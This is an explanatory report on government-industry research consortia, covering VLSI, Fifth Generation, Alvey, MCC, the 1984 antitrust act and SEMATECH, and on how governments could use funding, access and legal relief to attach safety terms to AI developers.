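# Government-industry research consortia and the governance of strategic AI

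## What a research consortium is and what a government can ask of its members

A research consortium is a body through which several organisations, often competitors, plan and pay for research together. Governments have paid for, joined or convened such bodies since the 1970s, at first in computer chips and early artificial intelligence. American examples include SEMATECH, a group of chip makers that received federal money between 1987 and 1996, and the Genesis Mission Consortium of 2025–2026. Recent consortia have included frontier developers, the companies that train some of the most capable AI models of their time.

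A government that joins a research consortium works with firms it does not control, and it often has something those firms want, such as money or access to a public laboratory. This raises the question of when a government can use such a partnership to set terms for private developers, and whether those terms can include safety.

### What sets a consortium apart

A consortium's defining feature is its joint plan. In a grant programme, an agency chooses and funds projects, and the recipients need never meet. Under a purchase contract, the government specifies a product and buys it. A trade association, like a consortium, is funded by dues from competing firms, but it spends them mostly on lobbying, statistics and publicity. Unlike all of these, a regulator can bind firms without their agreement. A consortium's rules apply only to its members, and a member that dislikes a rule can usually leave.

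American defence officials use the word "consortium" more loosely. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes their version in *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) as a pool of firms, universities and non-profits with an interest in one area of technology, from which the government can draw proposals. The government pays a management organisation, typically a non-profit, to recruit the members and pass the government's requests to them. The members need not do any research together.

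A consortium needs a way to decide how to spend its joint funds. *Lessons Learned from Public-Private Partnerships* (Peña, Slusarczuk and colleagues, 2021), a study written for DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, examines eight partnerships and describes two arrangements. In some partnerships, a governing body of executives sets the technical direction, which lets the partnership change course quickly. In others, the members vote, which takes longer but can build trust among them. A government that wants safety research on the agenda needs influence with the executives under the first arrangement and enough votes under the second.

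Government money usually comes with a cost share, the part of a joint budget that each side must pay. Partners can often cover their share with equipment or staff time instead of cash. Many partnerships also rely on membership fees.

### Why rivals join, and why governments do

Some research is worth more to an industry than to any one firm in it. Suppose a new cleaning process would earn each of three chip makers $4 million and cost $9 million to develop. No firm will pay for it alone. If they split the cost, each pays $3 million and comes out $1 million ahead. Now suppose the process would earn each firm $12 million, and each could keep its own version secret. All three might develop it separately, and the industry would spend $27 million to develop the same process three times.

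Secrets leak, though, so some of the benefit of one firm's research reaches other firms without payment. Economists call this a spillover. Where spillovers are large, each firm has a reason to wait for a rival to do the work and then copy it. A consortium addresses this problem by collecting contributions from the likely beneficiaries in advance. Economists modeled this reasoning formally in the 1980s, including in papers by Katz and by d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, which the National Academies' *Securing the Future* (2003) cites.

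The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024), for example, suggests that a partnership could develop a standard set of replacements for the hydrofluorocarbons that chip makers use throughout production. An international treaty increasingly restricts these gases because they warm the climate, and no single firm has the resources to find alternatives.

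Precompetitive research is work that is useful to a whole industry and done before firms compete on products. Firms share it more readily than work on their next product, but they can have few research needs in common. In *Using R&D Consortia for Commercial Innovation*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, Webre judged that the makers of high-resolution electronic displays and related systems used such different technologies that no single consortium could help them all, though several smaller ones might have worked on particular components.

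A government has its own reasons to join. Some of the benefit reaches firms and customers outside the consortium, who pay nothing, so members tend to spend too little even when they pool their money. Officials may also need the technology themselves, especially for defence, or want the industry to stay in the country. The National Academies committee found that partnerships had a mixed record. Those that had strengthened chip manufacturing had a clear research agenda, strong industry participation, intellectual property protection, and steady funding over several years.

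Peña and colleagues report that firms value the results less when they have no say in choosing projects. An official who insists on too many of the government's own priorities may therefore end up with a partnership that the firms no longer care about, and threatening to expel a firm would then have little effect.

### Four legal forms

Who may write the terms and what happens to a member that breaks them depend on the legal instrument the government uses to provide support. The United States has repeatedly used four such instruments.

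A grant is money that an agency gives for a public purpose without buying anything for itself. Congress can write terms into the law behind a programme, and the agency adds its own. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, sets government-wide rules in a document called the Uniform Guidance. The Congressional Research Service explains in *The Uniform Grants Regulation* (2026) that these rules bind agencies directly and bind recipients when an agency applies them to its awards. An agency that wants an exception has to persuade OMB to allow it.

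*Remedies for noncompliance*, a section of the federal regulations (eCFR), lists what an agency can do when a recipient breaks a grant term. The agency can begin by attaching special conditions to the award. If it decides that conditions will not fix the problem, it can withhold payments, refuse to cover the cost of the noncompliant activity, end the award or deny the project further money. It can also start debarment proceedings, which may bar the recipient from federal awards.

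Agencies can now end a grant even when the recipient has complied with its terms. Under the 2013 version of the Uniform Guidance, an agency could end a grant without the recipient's consent only if the recipient had failed to comply. Since 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service, an agency has also been able to end an award that "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities". In May 2026 OMB and 41 agencies proposed a replacement that would let OMB's later changes bind recipients without a separate rule from each agency, and would tell political appointees to use their own judgement on proposals instead of deferring to peer review. It would also give agencies wide discretion to end a grant at any time, according to the law firm McDermott in *OMB proposes major overhaul of Uniform Guidance*. Congress has barred OMB from making the rule final through December 11,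 2026. If grants include safety terms, an administration can use the power to end grants against a developer that takes safety lightly, but its successor can use the same power to cancel the safety programme.

In a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, under Title 15 of the U.S. Code, a federal laboratory contributes staff, facilities, equipment or intellectual property, but gives its outside partner no federal money. The partner contributes similar resources or cash. The laboratory's director negotiates the terms, and the parent agency can then reject the agreement or demand changes, normally within 30 days.

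The partner receives no federal payment that the government could withhold. The government can withdraw its people and equipment, and it keeps some rights over inventions. The partner may obtain an exclusive licence to what the laboratory's employees invent under the agreement, but in exceptional circumstances the government can force it to license the invention to somebody else. The grounds include a broken promise to manufacture in the United States and a health or safety need that the partner has not reasonably met. The health or safety ground lets officials make a useful invention more widely available, but it gives them no say over how the partner conducts its research.

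An other transaction is a federal agreement that is exempt from most procurement and grant rules. It is called "other" because it is not a contract, grant or cooperative agreement. According to *Other Transaction Authority (OTA)* by MITRE, a non-profit that advises federal agencies, the rules that don't apply include the main procurement regulation and the government's cost accounting standards. Only agencies authorized by Congress can use other transactions. Agency officials and the firm start with what GAO calls a "blank sheet of paper" and negotiate all the terms, including penalties.

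An official can therefore propose nearly any term in an other transaction, but the firm can usually refuse. GAO warns that this freedom can weaken accountability and transparency. In defence work, other transactions also offer a large reward, because a firm that wins a prototype project in competition and completes it can receive the production order without competing again. The risk of losing that order may do more than any penalty clause to make the firm meet its commitments.

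The last form uses a partnership intermediary, which is a state or local government body, or a non-profit with ties to one, that a US agency engages to link it with firms and universities. Under the U.S. Code section *Use of partnership intermediaries* (2022), the director of a federal laboratory may engage an intermediary with the approval of the department concerned. In the arrangement described in the Department of Energy's *Partnership Intermediary Agreement (PIA) Guide* (2026), a programme office in the department sets the goals, chooses the participants and drafts the milestones. The intermediary handles the outreach and paperwork, and signs a business-to-business agreement with each participant.

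The department keeps control in two ways. First, certain articles in its agreement with the intermediary are labelled "required flow down", and the intermediary must copy them into every agreement it signs with a participant. Second, participants are paid by milestone. A participant submits proof that it has finished a step, three sets of officials check the proof, and the participant is paid only if they approve. A safety requirement could be imposed in either way, as a flow-down article or as a milestone. The guide's own list of articles covers matters such as export controls, the protection of commercial information and a preference for domestic participants.

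### Five sources of leverage

Leverage is what a government can offer or withhold to make a firm accept a term. The examples below concern Larch, an invented AI developer.

Money is the most obvious source of government leverage over a consortium's members. An agency might offer to pay half of a joint research budget if Larch publishes the results of its safety tests. The agency's leverage depends on how much Larch needs the money. A start-up may sign at once, while a company that can raise billions from investors can decline and lose little.

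Access to public resources can persuade a firm when money does not. Governments own supercomputers, specialised laboratories and scientific data, and employ people with security clearances and knowledge of weapons. A national laboratory could let Larch train a model on its data on the condition that laboratory staff can examine the result. The government has less leverage once Larch can find or build an equivalent elsewhere.

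A government can also offer legal relief. Competitors who cooperate risk a lawsuit under antitrust law, which forbids agreements that restrain competition, and a winning plaintiff can ordinarily collect three times the loss. In 1984 the U.S. Congress required courts to judge joint research ventures by their actual effects on competition rather than treat them as automatically illegal, and it limited plaintiffs to actual damages. Congress broadened the law in the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*, and the current *Rule of reason standard* in the U.S. Code also covers bodies that develop technical standards. To qualify for the limit on damages, a venture must notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission. A government could ask for more than this light condition. For example, it could let Larch and two rivals compare notes on dangerous failures, free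 from antitrust suits, if they send the same notes to a public testing body.

A government can set conditions on what it buys, as any large customer can. A defence ministry will buy Larch's software only if Larch reports serious malfunctions within a day. Larch may comply for as long as it wants to keep the ministry as a customer, and the condition can apply to parts of the company that no research budget covers.

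Regulation applies to firms whether or not they join a consortium, and its use in a partnership is often indirect. For example, a new law might require yearly inspections of AI developers but exempt Larch as long as it follows its consortium's safety rules. Even a bill that never passes might have some effect, since a firm may accept a mild term in the hope of avoiding a harsher one. This influence is hard to prove because firms seldom say they acted because of a threat.

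### Safety terms and the more common kinds

A term counts here as a safety term when its purpose is to find, prevent or reduce harm that the technology itself could do. There are four kinds:

- A safety set-aside is a part of a joint research budget reserved for work on safety. Larch's consortium must spend a tenth of its funds on finding out why models deceive their users.
- A conduct condition is a rule that a participant must follow to receive support or stay a member. Larch loses its seat if it releases a model without a written assessment of the risks.
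- An access term is a promise to let a government body test or inspect a participant's systems. Larch hands each new model to public testers a month before release.
- A joint standard is a technical specification written through a consortium and adopted by its members or their suppliers. Larch and its rivals agree on one way to measure whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

These require very different things of a firm. Larch can honour a set-aside without changing any of its products, and an accountant can check that the money went where it should. A conduct condition affects the company's private decisions, so firms would probably resist it more. An access term gives officials information, but they may learn of a danger and be unable to act on it unless another rule lets them delay a release. A joint standard can spread well beyond the consortium if suppliers adopt it, though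 competitors who write a standard together have some interest in choosing one they already meet.

Governments more often ask for terms on security, intellectual property and domestic production. Security terms, such as export controls and background checks on staff, protect a technology from thieves and foreign rivals. Intellectual-property terms settle who owns the results and who may use them. Domestic-production terms, like the manufacturing preference in the CRADA statute, keep factories and jobs at home. Peña and colleagues drew 32 lessons from their eight cases and from interviews with 54 people, and sorted them under eight headings, which include intellectual property and security but not safety. They studied microelectronics, where few people feared that the product itself would harm the public, so the omission is weak evidence about what a government could obtain from AI developers.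 It does suggest that officials who borrow the usual partnership template will have to add safety terms themselves.

Security terms and safety terms can be hard to tell apart. A rule that Larch must guard its model against theft is a security term, even though a thief might use the model to do harm. A test of whether the same model can plan a cyberattack is an access term for safety, even if an intelligence agency runs it, because the test checks for a danger in the model. A government may have obtained many security terms without obtaining any safety terms.

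In principle, a government could use any of the five sources of leverage to secure any of the four kinds of safety term. The record of the past fifty years can show which sources have secured which terms.

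## The first chip and AI consortia, 1976–1987

### Japan's VLSI project

In 1976 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) brought five rival electronics firms into a joint programme on very-large-scale integration (VLSI), the technique of packing a great many circuits onto one chip. The five were Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba. MITI's successor, METI, lists seven members, including a company jointly owned by some of the five.

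Japanese engineers feared that they were about to fall behind the Americans. Shoji Tanaka, a professor at the University of Tokyo, called for joint work in a December 1974 report. *The Man Behind the Scenes of the VSLI Project* (Shimura, 2016) recounts that Japan was then just starting to produce memory chips that held about a thousand bits, and that Tanaka had heard from the United States of chips that would hold a million. In 1975 a senior member of NTT, the national telephone company, visited IBM and saw what he took to be such a chip. *The VLSI Research Project, 1976–1980* (Fransman, 2009) treats that visit as the immediate cause of the VLSI project.

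The programme cost about ¥70 billion over four years, of which government subsidies covered ¥29 billion, or about 41%. The firms also got tax relief because they worked through a research association, a legal form Japan created in 1961. According to *Government-Promoted Collective Research and Development in Japan* (Hane, 1990), a study for the US Department of Energy, members could count whatever they spent on running the association as a loss and write off three-quarters of the cost of experimental facilities within three years.

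About 100 researchers from the five firms and the government's Electro Technical Laboratory worked full time in a joint laboratory on premises leased from NEC. Yasuo Tarui of the Electro Technical Laboratory directed the joint laboratory. In *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation* (Semiconductor History Museum of Japan), Tarui attributes its success partly to the choice of research subjects. The laboratory worked on basic problems that all five firms shared, such as how to etch finer patterns and grow better crystals. It left chip design to the companies' own laboratories because that work was close to the products on which they competed.

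The museum, run by a society of industry veterans, calls the project highly successful. Japan's chip makers did overtake their American rivals in world market share, but only in 1986, six years after the association closed. A speaker at a National Academies symposium also said that Japanese chip firms hardly collaborated during the 1980s. The joint research may have taken years to help the firms, or they may have overtaken their rivals mainly through their own manufacturing skill. American officials complained that the Japanese government had unfairly targeted an industry for growth.

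### The Fifth Generation project

MITI's next large venture, the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, was in artificial intelligence. It began in 1982 at a new central laboratory, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), which Japan's computer makers owned as members. Its researchers wanted to build machines that reason from stored knowledge. ICOT's *Aim of the Project* names the method as logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the computer derives what follows. For example, the computer would conclude that Ann is Cara's grandmother from "Ann is Ben's mother", "Ben is Cara's father" and a rule defining grandmothers. ICOT planned to run many such deductions at once on specially built parallel computers.

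*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports that the project spent ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, between 1982 and 1992 and employed around 100 young engineers. A follow-up project ran for two more years. The government paid for the research, whereas firms had paid more than half the cost of the VLSI project. Companies mainly contributed people, whom they lent to ICOT for three years at a time.

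ICOT settled on logic programming at the start. According to its own *R&D History of the FGCS Project*, it divided the work into three stages and intended to plan each in detail only at the end of the previous one. The budget was to depend on what the researchers had achieved. This gave MITI a regular chance to change the terms, though the criterion was technical progress. *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, an outside assessment, still found the arrangement too rigid. It judged that ICOT had fixed much of the project's duration, phases, milestones and hardware in advance, as if developing an industrial product, and that ten years of basic research cannot be planned that way.

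Outside computer scientists who reviewed the project in June 1992 judged its technical work more favorably. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised ICOT for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both machines and software, and for the speed it gained from parallel computing. The other outside assessment also credited the project with raising Japan's scientific prestige and sending experienced researchers back to industry.

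Critics pointed to the lack of commercial results. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, reply that the government never aimed at industrial competitiveness and was paying for basic research to benefit the international community. This defence is only partly convincing. Shapiro (1992), looking back at a report he had written ten years earlier, found that he had described two aims, which were to do original research that would answer the charge that Japan only exploited foreign ideas, and to develop systems for the major computer applications of the coming decade.

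### Alvey and ESPRIT

The Fifth Generation project had its quickest effect outside Japan. In 1982, at the computer industry's request, the British government set up a committee under John Alvey to consider a national programme of joint research. Margaret Thatcher's government had come to office opposed to picking industrial winners, but it accepted the committee's report. Keliher (1987), in *Policy-Making in Information Technology*, a doctoral thesis based on 61 interviews, treats that decision as a repudiation of the government's own philosophy.

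Ministers announced the Alvey Programme in April 1983. It covered software engineering, VLSI chips, "intelligent knowledge based systems" (then the name for much of AI) and how people interact with computers. The budget was about £350 million over five years, according to Hansard (1983), the record of Parliament. Universities would do £50 million of the research, fully funded by the government. Industry would do the other £300 million and pay for half of it, so the public share came to £200 million, or 57%.

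The committee had wanted the government to pay 90% of the cost of some industrial projects. Ministers refused because they thought a firm paying only a tenth might do research for its own sake and lose interest in using it. They also required every company to share know-how and results with its project partners, and to license results on reasonable terms to others in the programme, and to outsiders if the results would not otherwise be used. Lord Avebury, a Liberal peer, objected that the committee had made wide dissemination a condition of the 90% grants, while the government was asking for it in return for 50%. He expected fewer firms to join as a result.

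Many firms joined anyway. Keliher reports that the programme committed £150 million to 115 firms for 198 projects. A 50% subsidy was evidently enough to get firms to promise to share their research. But the promise was easy to make, since each firm also gained access to its partners' results and industry had asked for the programme.

In one of the early projects, the computer maker ICL planned a system with the Department of Health and Social Security to help the public find their way through complicated legislation. Plessey, an electronics firm, proposed a word processor controlled entirely by voice. Hansard (1984) also records plans for an "intelligent" alarm system for oil recovery and other industrial processes.

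A small directorate in the Department of Industry ran the programme. Its head, Brian Oakley, had been secretary of the public council that funded science and engineering research. Some of its staff came from the companies, and a board of industrialists supervised it. Keliher concludes that the government had entered this arrangement "from a position of weakness". The companies had the technical expertise, ran the major projects and held a dominant place in the directorate. They steered the programme towards the interests of large defence and telecommunications firms.

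The public funders' influence over Alvey bore little relation to what they paid, because money gave a department leverage only if it also had staff who could tell the firms how to use it. The Department of Industry put in £110 million, more than half of the public money, and by Keliher's account had less say over policy than any other group. It lacked people who understood the technology, and by the time it tried to reassert itself, the main decisions were out of its reach. The Ministry of Defence put in £40 million and sent its own staff, who dominated several advisory panels and were especially strong in the chip programme. Lord Flowers, a physicist, warned the House of Lords in January 1984 that their dominance there might lead the programme to misjudge the commercial market. Academics had little say in setting up Alvey, but their expertise gave them a powerful influence over the AI and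 human-computer work.

In *Look Back in Alvey*, Oakley judges that industry and universities worked together better after the programme and that the country gained skilled technologists and new techniques, but that the work had not yet led to many commercially successful products. He blames high interest rates, among other things, for discouraging the investment needed to turn research into products. As the programme's director, Oakley had an interest in blaming outside conditions, though he could have claimed more success than he did. Stansell, in *Alvey Provides Model for Collaboration*, also emphasises the lasting habit of cooperation, including among competing companies.

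In 1984 the European Community started a similar programme, the European Strategic Programme for Research and Development in Information Technology (ESPRIT), at a planned cost of about $1.3 billion. Under a cost-share rule like Alvey's, the Community normally paid half of a project's cost and the participants paid the rest. In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, Treleaven considers the Japanese project's main effect outside Japan to be the change in how governments organised such research. European companies and universities had previously had very little contact, even within one country.

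### MCC and the Cyc project

In 1982 a group of American electronics firms formed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) as their own response to Japan. The IC² Institute's *R&D Collaboration on Trial* describes MCC as the first for-profit research consortium in the United States. Its founder was William Norris of the computer maker Control Data. Bobby Ray Inman, a retired admiral who had headed the National Security Agency, became its first chief executive in January 1983.

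MCC had 12 charter members, according to *Computer consortium on course* (Bivens, 1985), and 20 members by 1987. It later grew to more than 70 companies with a budget of $70 million, the Los Angeles Times' *Technology & Telecommunications* reported when MCC's third chief left. The companies funded the research, so they also decided what it should be. The most important public help at the start came from local alliances of public bodies and businesses that helped bring MCC to Austin, Texas. Federal officials had no research grant that they could withhold from MCC.

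One of MCC's projects was Cyc, an attempt to write down the common knowledge that people take for granted and computers lack. A computer given a sentence about a woman leaving her umbrella on a train may not infer that she no longer has it. Cyc's staff tried to supply millions of such facts and rules by hand. They were still at work about ten years later, when Tech Monitor's *America's flagship pre-competitive research co-operative returns to its roots* described the project. By then MCC had spun off a company to sell holographic data storage.

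These results fell well short of what the founders had promised. Texas Monthly's *Is MCC Obsolete* judged that MCC had gone from high early promise to near collapse in little more than a decade. Nothing in MCC's early history gave the federal government much say over its conduct. The government's most important contribution to MCC and later consortia was a change in the law.

### The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984

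American companies that wanted to pool research worried that a court would treat their agreement as illegal per se, without asking whether it had done any harm, and award treble damages. An assistant secretary of commerce told Congress that no major company's lawyer would let a chief executive take that risk. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, later recalled at a National Academies symposium that antitrust concerns had kept chip makers from discussing their work with one another except at certain conferences.

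The fear of antitrust liability was real, but its extent is hard to judge. MCC's members had gone ahead in 1982 without a new law. The Act's sponsors repeatedly called it a clarification of antitrust law rather than a revision. Wright's 1986 legal commentary, *The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984*, does not attribute the uncertainty to inconsistent court rulings. Senator Joseph Biden said the bill was meant to send a positive signal to businesses already prepared to invest in joint research.

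The U.S. Congress' *National Cooperative Research Act of 1984* (1984) first defines the ventures it protects. Two or more parties may do theoretical work, run experiments, build and test prototypes, and exchange research information. They may also set up a laboratory, apply for patents and license the results. The definition leaves out several things that competitors might do under cover of research:

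- They may not exchange information on costs, prices, sales or marketing unless the research reasonably requires it.
- They may not agree to restrict, require or otherwise involve themselves in one another's production or marketing, except for intellectual property that the venture itself develops.
- They may not restrict a member's other research, or the sale of inventions made elsewhere, unless they reasonably need to do so to protect the venture's secrets.

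Such conduct is not automatically illegal, but it falls outside the Act.

For a venture that meets the definition, a court must apply the rule of reason and consider all the factors that affect competition, including competition in research. A joint laboratory that lets two small firms catch up with a large one would probably pass, but one that every firm in an industry joined might not if they all stopped looking for alternatives.

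The rule of reason applies automatically. To limit damages as well, the parties must notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing their agreement, identifying themselves and stating the venture's purpose. One of the agencies then has 30 days to publish a general description in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal. The limit on damages takes effect on publication, or after the 30 days if the agency misses its deadline. The venture must report any change in membership within 90 days of the change. Everything it files beyond the published description stays confidential, except in legal proceedings under a protective order.

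Suppose two chip makers use their joint laboratory to shut out a supplier, which proves in court that they broke antitrust law and cost it $10 million. If they haven't filed a notice under the Act, they could owe $30 million. If they have filed one and it covers the conduct, they owe $10 million, plus interest and the supplier's legal costs. The Act also discourages weak cases by letting a court order a plaintiff to pay the defendants' legal fees if the suit was frivolous or brought in bad faith.

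Congress extended the law to joint production in 1993, so that companies could share a factory as well as a laboratory. In return for the limit on damages, Congress required a production venture to have its principal facilities in the United States. Each party, and whoever controlled it, also had to be American or come from a country whose antitrust law treated American firms in such ventures no less favorably than its own.

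A further amendment in 2004 extended the act to organisations that develop voluntary technical standards. To be eligible, an organisation must be open, balance the interests involved, follow due process, allow appeals and work by consensus. The U.S. Department of Justice's current guide, *Filing a Notification Under the NCRPA*, notes that the definition of such an organisation does not include the companies taking part in it. A company that helps to write a standard therefore cannot rely on the organisation's notice to limit its own liability for damages.

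### Terms on safety and use

The Act contains no safety term and gives officials little chance to add one. The government learns the members' names and their general purpose. It may open an investigation if the filing raises an antitrust concern, but under the department's manual, staff must still prepare the notice for publication. Officials therefore cannot withhold protection from firms that have filed completely until they agree to other terms. Congress would have to write any safety condition into the law, as it did with the condition on production in 1993.

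The 1984 definition could have discouraged rivals in a research venture from agreeing to keep a new product off the market after finding it dangerous. The Act would not have protected this agreement, because the firms would have been restricting one another's marketing. A court might still have found the agreement reasonable under ordinary antitrust law, but the firms would have risked treble damages, as they had before the Act. AI developers who want to cooperate on safety have since run into a similar problem.

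Alvey's published conditions dealt with money, know-how and licences. The programme's one term on use required firms to get a minister's agreement before exploiting results outside the European Economic Community. Asked in November 1985 how ministers would decide, John Butcher, a junior industry minister, said the test would be "the national interest" under the conditions of the time. No such case had yet arisen (Hansard, 1985). This conduct condition was meant to keep the benefits at home, and it shows that firms would accept some government control over what they did with their research.

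The Alvey committee had also recommended security guarantees where multinational firms took part. Lord Bruce, speaking for the Labour opposition, complained in 1983 that the government's statement did not emphasize the guarantees.

The military uses of Alvey research attracted attention. Butcher told a member of Parliament that none of the research at GEC, a large electronics and defence firm, was purely for defence, and that almost all of it could serve defence or civilian purposes. The government did not try to separate the two uses. The Ministry of Defence explained in Hansard (1988) that it had joined because the technologies were relevant to defence systems.

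In Japan, ICOT's statement of aims covers inference, programming languages and parallel machines, and accounts of the VLSI laboratory concern chip-making and teamwork. None of these mentions safety, which is unsurprising because the most advanced AI programs of the period drew conclusions from rules that people had typed in. When the House of Lords discussed Alvey in April 1983, peers asked about small firms, university places, trade unions and the eight months that ministers had taken to reply to the report, but nobody asked whether the technology itself might do harm. There is no sign that governments asked these firms for safety terms.

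### What policymakers believed by 1987

By the mid-1980s, politicians of very different parties believed joint research would help their industries compete with Japan. The House of Representatives passed its version of the American bill 417–0, and the Senate passed a similar one 97–0. In Britain, Labour welcomed the Alvey programme as a sign that the Conservatives had come round to public funding.

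They had good evidence that their industries were in trouble. Wright notes that the United States lost world market share in seven of ten high-technology sectors between 1965 and 1980. They had much weaker evidence that consortia would help. Most of it came from Japan, where MITI could exempt participants in approved joint research from antitrust law, and where the VLSI project had preceded a run of commercial success. Hane counts 107 research associations formed in Japan by May 1988, but foreign politicians paid most attention to the famous VLSI association. Economists did not compare the consortia statistically until later.

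Supporters of the American law also argued that fear of antitrust suits was holding down research spending. Wright's figures give this claim limited support. Company spending on research fell for part of the 1970s but then grew by 6.6% a year between 1976 and 1984, under the old law.

Information about Japan's AI programme was poor as well. Lord Trefgarne, the minister who presented Alvey to the Lords, admitted he had no reliable figures on Japanese spending beyond those in the committee's report, but was sure it was "fairly substantial". In the following year's debate, the Earl of Bessborough cited an estimate of $500 million for the Fifth Generation project. On Ishikawa's figures, the project spent less than that in its ten years.

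It was too early to settle the question from the AI programmes. In 1987 the Fifth Generation project was halfway through, Alvey had a year to run and MCC was replacing its first chief executive. Wright had advised Congress to wait for evidence on the 1984 Act before relaxing antitrust law further. Industry and governments were already planning more consortia. An industry-backed British committee asked for a $1.5 billion successor to Alvey, as The Scientist reported in *U.K. Panel Seeks $1.5 Billion to Extend Alvey Computer Project*. In the United States, the chip makers and the Defense Department founded SEMATECH.

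## SEMATECH under federal funding, 1987–1996

Fourteen American chip makers founded SEMATECH in August 1987, and in December Congress authorised the Defense Department to help pay for its research. The consortium spent about $200 million a year, roughly half of it public money. Unlike MCC, which had started without a federal research grant, SEMATECH depended on one, so the government could use the threat of withholding it as leverage.

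### How the chip makers won federal support

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip makers' trade body, began planning SEMATECH in 1986. The 14 founders, which included IBM, Intel, AT&T, Motorola and Texas Instruments, together had about 80% of American chip-making capacity. According to *DRAM Scam*, a hostile account in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, the planners first considered making memory chips for sale. The few American firms still selling such chips did not want a new rival, and IBM feared it would have to buy whatever SEMATECH could not sell elsewhere. The founders settled for research on manufacturing methods, which each member could use in its own factories. This narrower plan also fitted the National Cooperative Research Act, which did not yet cover joint production.

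The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, supplied a military justification in February 1987. GAO's *The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities* (1989) recounts that the board's task force compared 25 semiconductor products and processes and found Japanese companies ahead in 12 and American companies ahead in five. The task force recommended a chip manufacturing institute with government support. Benzmiller's doctoral dissertation, *Assessing the Success of Dual Use Programs* (2011), points out that this recommendation closely matched the industry's own plan, and that Robert Noyce of Intel and other industry leaders sat on the task force. Congress was therefore relying partly on advice from people whose companies would benefit.

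The Defense Department became the sponsor largely because it had the money. A former Commerce Department official told GAO that only national security could justify federal participation, and that no other agency had enough funds. In April 1988 the Secretary of Defense assigned DARPA to oversee the consortium.

### The forecast of 1987

*The Benefits and Risks of Federal Funding for Sematech* (Webre, 1987) assessed the plan on behalf of the Congressional Budget Office while Congress was deciding whether to take part. At that point the planners wanted about $250 million a year for six years, including $100 million a year from the federal government. Webre estimated that this would raise American spending on research into commercial chip manufacturing by about a third.

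Chip firms spent only 10% to 15% of their research budgets on manufacturing, partly because rivals could copy the results. Webre cites a study of market shares in which inventors kept the lead in three-quarters of cases when a device was radically new, but in only about a third when it improved on an older one. Firms therefore had good reason to spend on new designs instead. Most equipment makers were too small to make up for the missing manufacturing research. If SEMATECH did that research, cheaper chips would also benefit computer makers and their customers.

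Webre expected the armed forces to benefit less, and their direct benefits to be long-term and incidental. Webre also doubted that SEMATECH could return American firms to their 1970s market share, because Japanese firms would keep improving and producers from other countries would enter the market.

The plan carried several risks. Members might take the results to their own factories abroad. A single research programme might back the wrong technology, whereas separate firms would have tried several. Members might also lose interest once business improved, as they had with an earlier joint effort, Operation Leapfrog, during the boom of 1983–1984. Finally, officials would have to accept the role of a "silent partner". In other applied research, such as NASA's, the government set the agenda and consulted industry, but Webre thought industry would have to set the agenda for SEMATECH.

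### The terms of the grant

Congress largely followed that advice. The terms appear in the United States Code's *Semiconductor Research* (2015), the chapter of federal law that covers SEMATECH. It directs the Secretary of Defense to make grants to the consortium under a memorandum of understanding, which had to include these requirements:

- SEMATECH would write an operating plan every year "in consultation with" the Secretary and an advisory council.
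- Federal, state and local money together would cover no more than half the cost of the research.
- An independent commercial auditor would report each year on whether SEMATECH had spent the federal money in keeping with the law, its charter and its plan.
- SEMATECH would work with the Energy Department's laboratories and with American universities.
- The Defense Department could use SEMATECH's technology as a member could, and give it to defence contractors for military work, but could not give it to anyone for commercial use.
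- SEMATECH would transfer its technology to its members as quickly as possible.

Congress exempted the memorandum from procurement rules. The grant supported a year's programme of work, which SEMATECH could change as it learned more. CSIS's *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, a Washington think tank's study of SEMATECH's lessons, argues that the industry was changing so fast that a contract with fixed targets would very likely have broken up the consortium.

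Congress's terms for funding SEMATECH covered money, planning and intellectual property. One security provision placed exports of SEMATECH's technology under the general export-control law instead of the law on arms exports. None of the terms covered safety. SEMATECH itself had 14 technical advisory boards by 1989, one of which dealt with environmental safety.

### What DARPA could order

Each member had one vote on SEMATECH's board, however much it paid. Annual dues generally ran from $1 million to $15 million, depending on how many chips a company sold or bought. An association of American equipment and materials suppliers also had a vote, but DARPA's programme manager attended without one. The board chose the chief executive and set general policy. A second board of technical executives, on which DARPA's manager also sat, set research priorities. A member had to give two years' notice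 before leaving.

The companies lent SEMATECH much of its staff. In 1991 it employed 716 people, of whom 219 were on loan, typically for two years. The loaned staff made up nearly 60% of the technical workforce and took what they learned back to their employers. SEMATECH promised not to hire any of them permanently unless the employer agreed, which made it safer for a company to send its best engineers. One senior engineer told GAO that his company had screened seven applicants for each one it sent to be interviewed.

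DARPA had the most leverage before it paid anything. In the spring of 1988 it delayed signing the memorandum until SEMATECH promised a plan with clearer tasks and milestones and agreed to commit 20% of its budget to outside projects. According to Benzmiller's chronology, DARPA also told the board to appoint a chief executive or lose the funding. Noyce, a co-inventor of the integrated circuit, took the job.

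Once the grants began, DARPA could enforce the financial terms. SEMATECH's accountant had to certify the members' contributions before each federal payment. A Navy research office in Austin, Texas, where SEMATECH had its headquarters, approved the payments. By July 1989 the members had paid in about $143 million and DARPA about $142 million. The consortium had to pay some costs, such as most of its public relations, entirely from members' money.

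DARPA had much less say over the research. It approved SEMATECH's operating plans, and the consortium consulted it before large changes, but Congress had limited the Defense Department's power to alter the programme. DARPA could not order a particular project or outvote the members. It could have refused to approve a plan, but that would have stopped a programme Congress had told the department to fund. SEMATECH's chief administrative officer said DARPA had improved the consortium's planning without trying to manage it closely or push it towards defence work.

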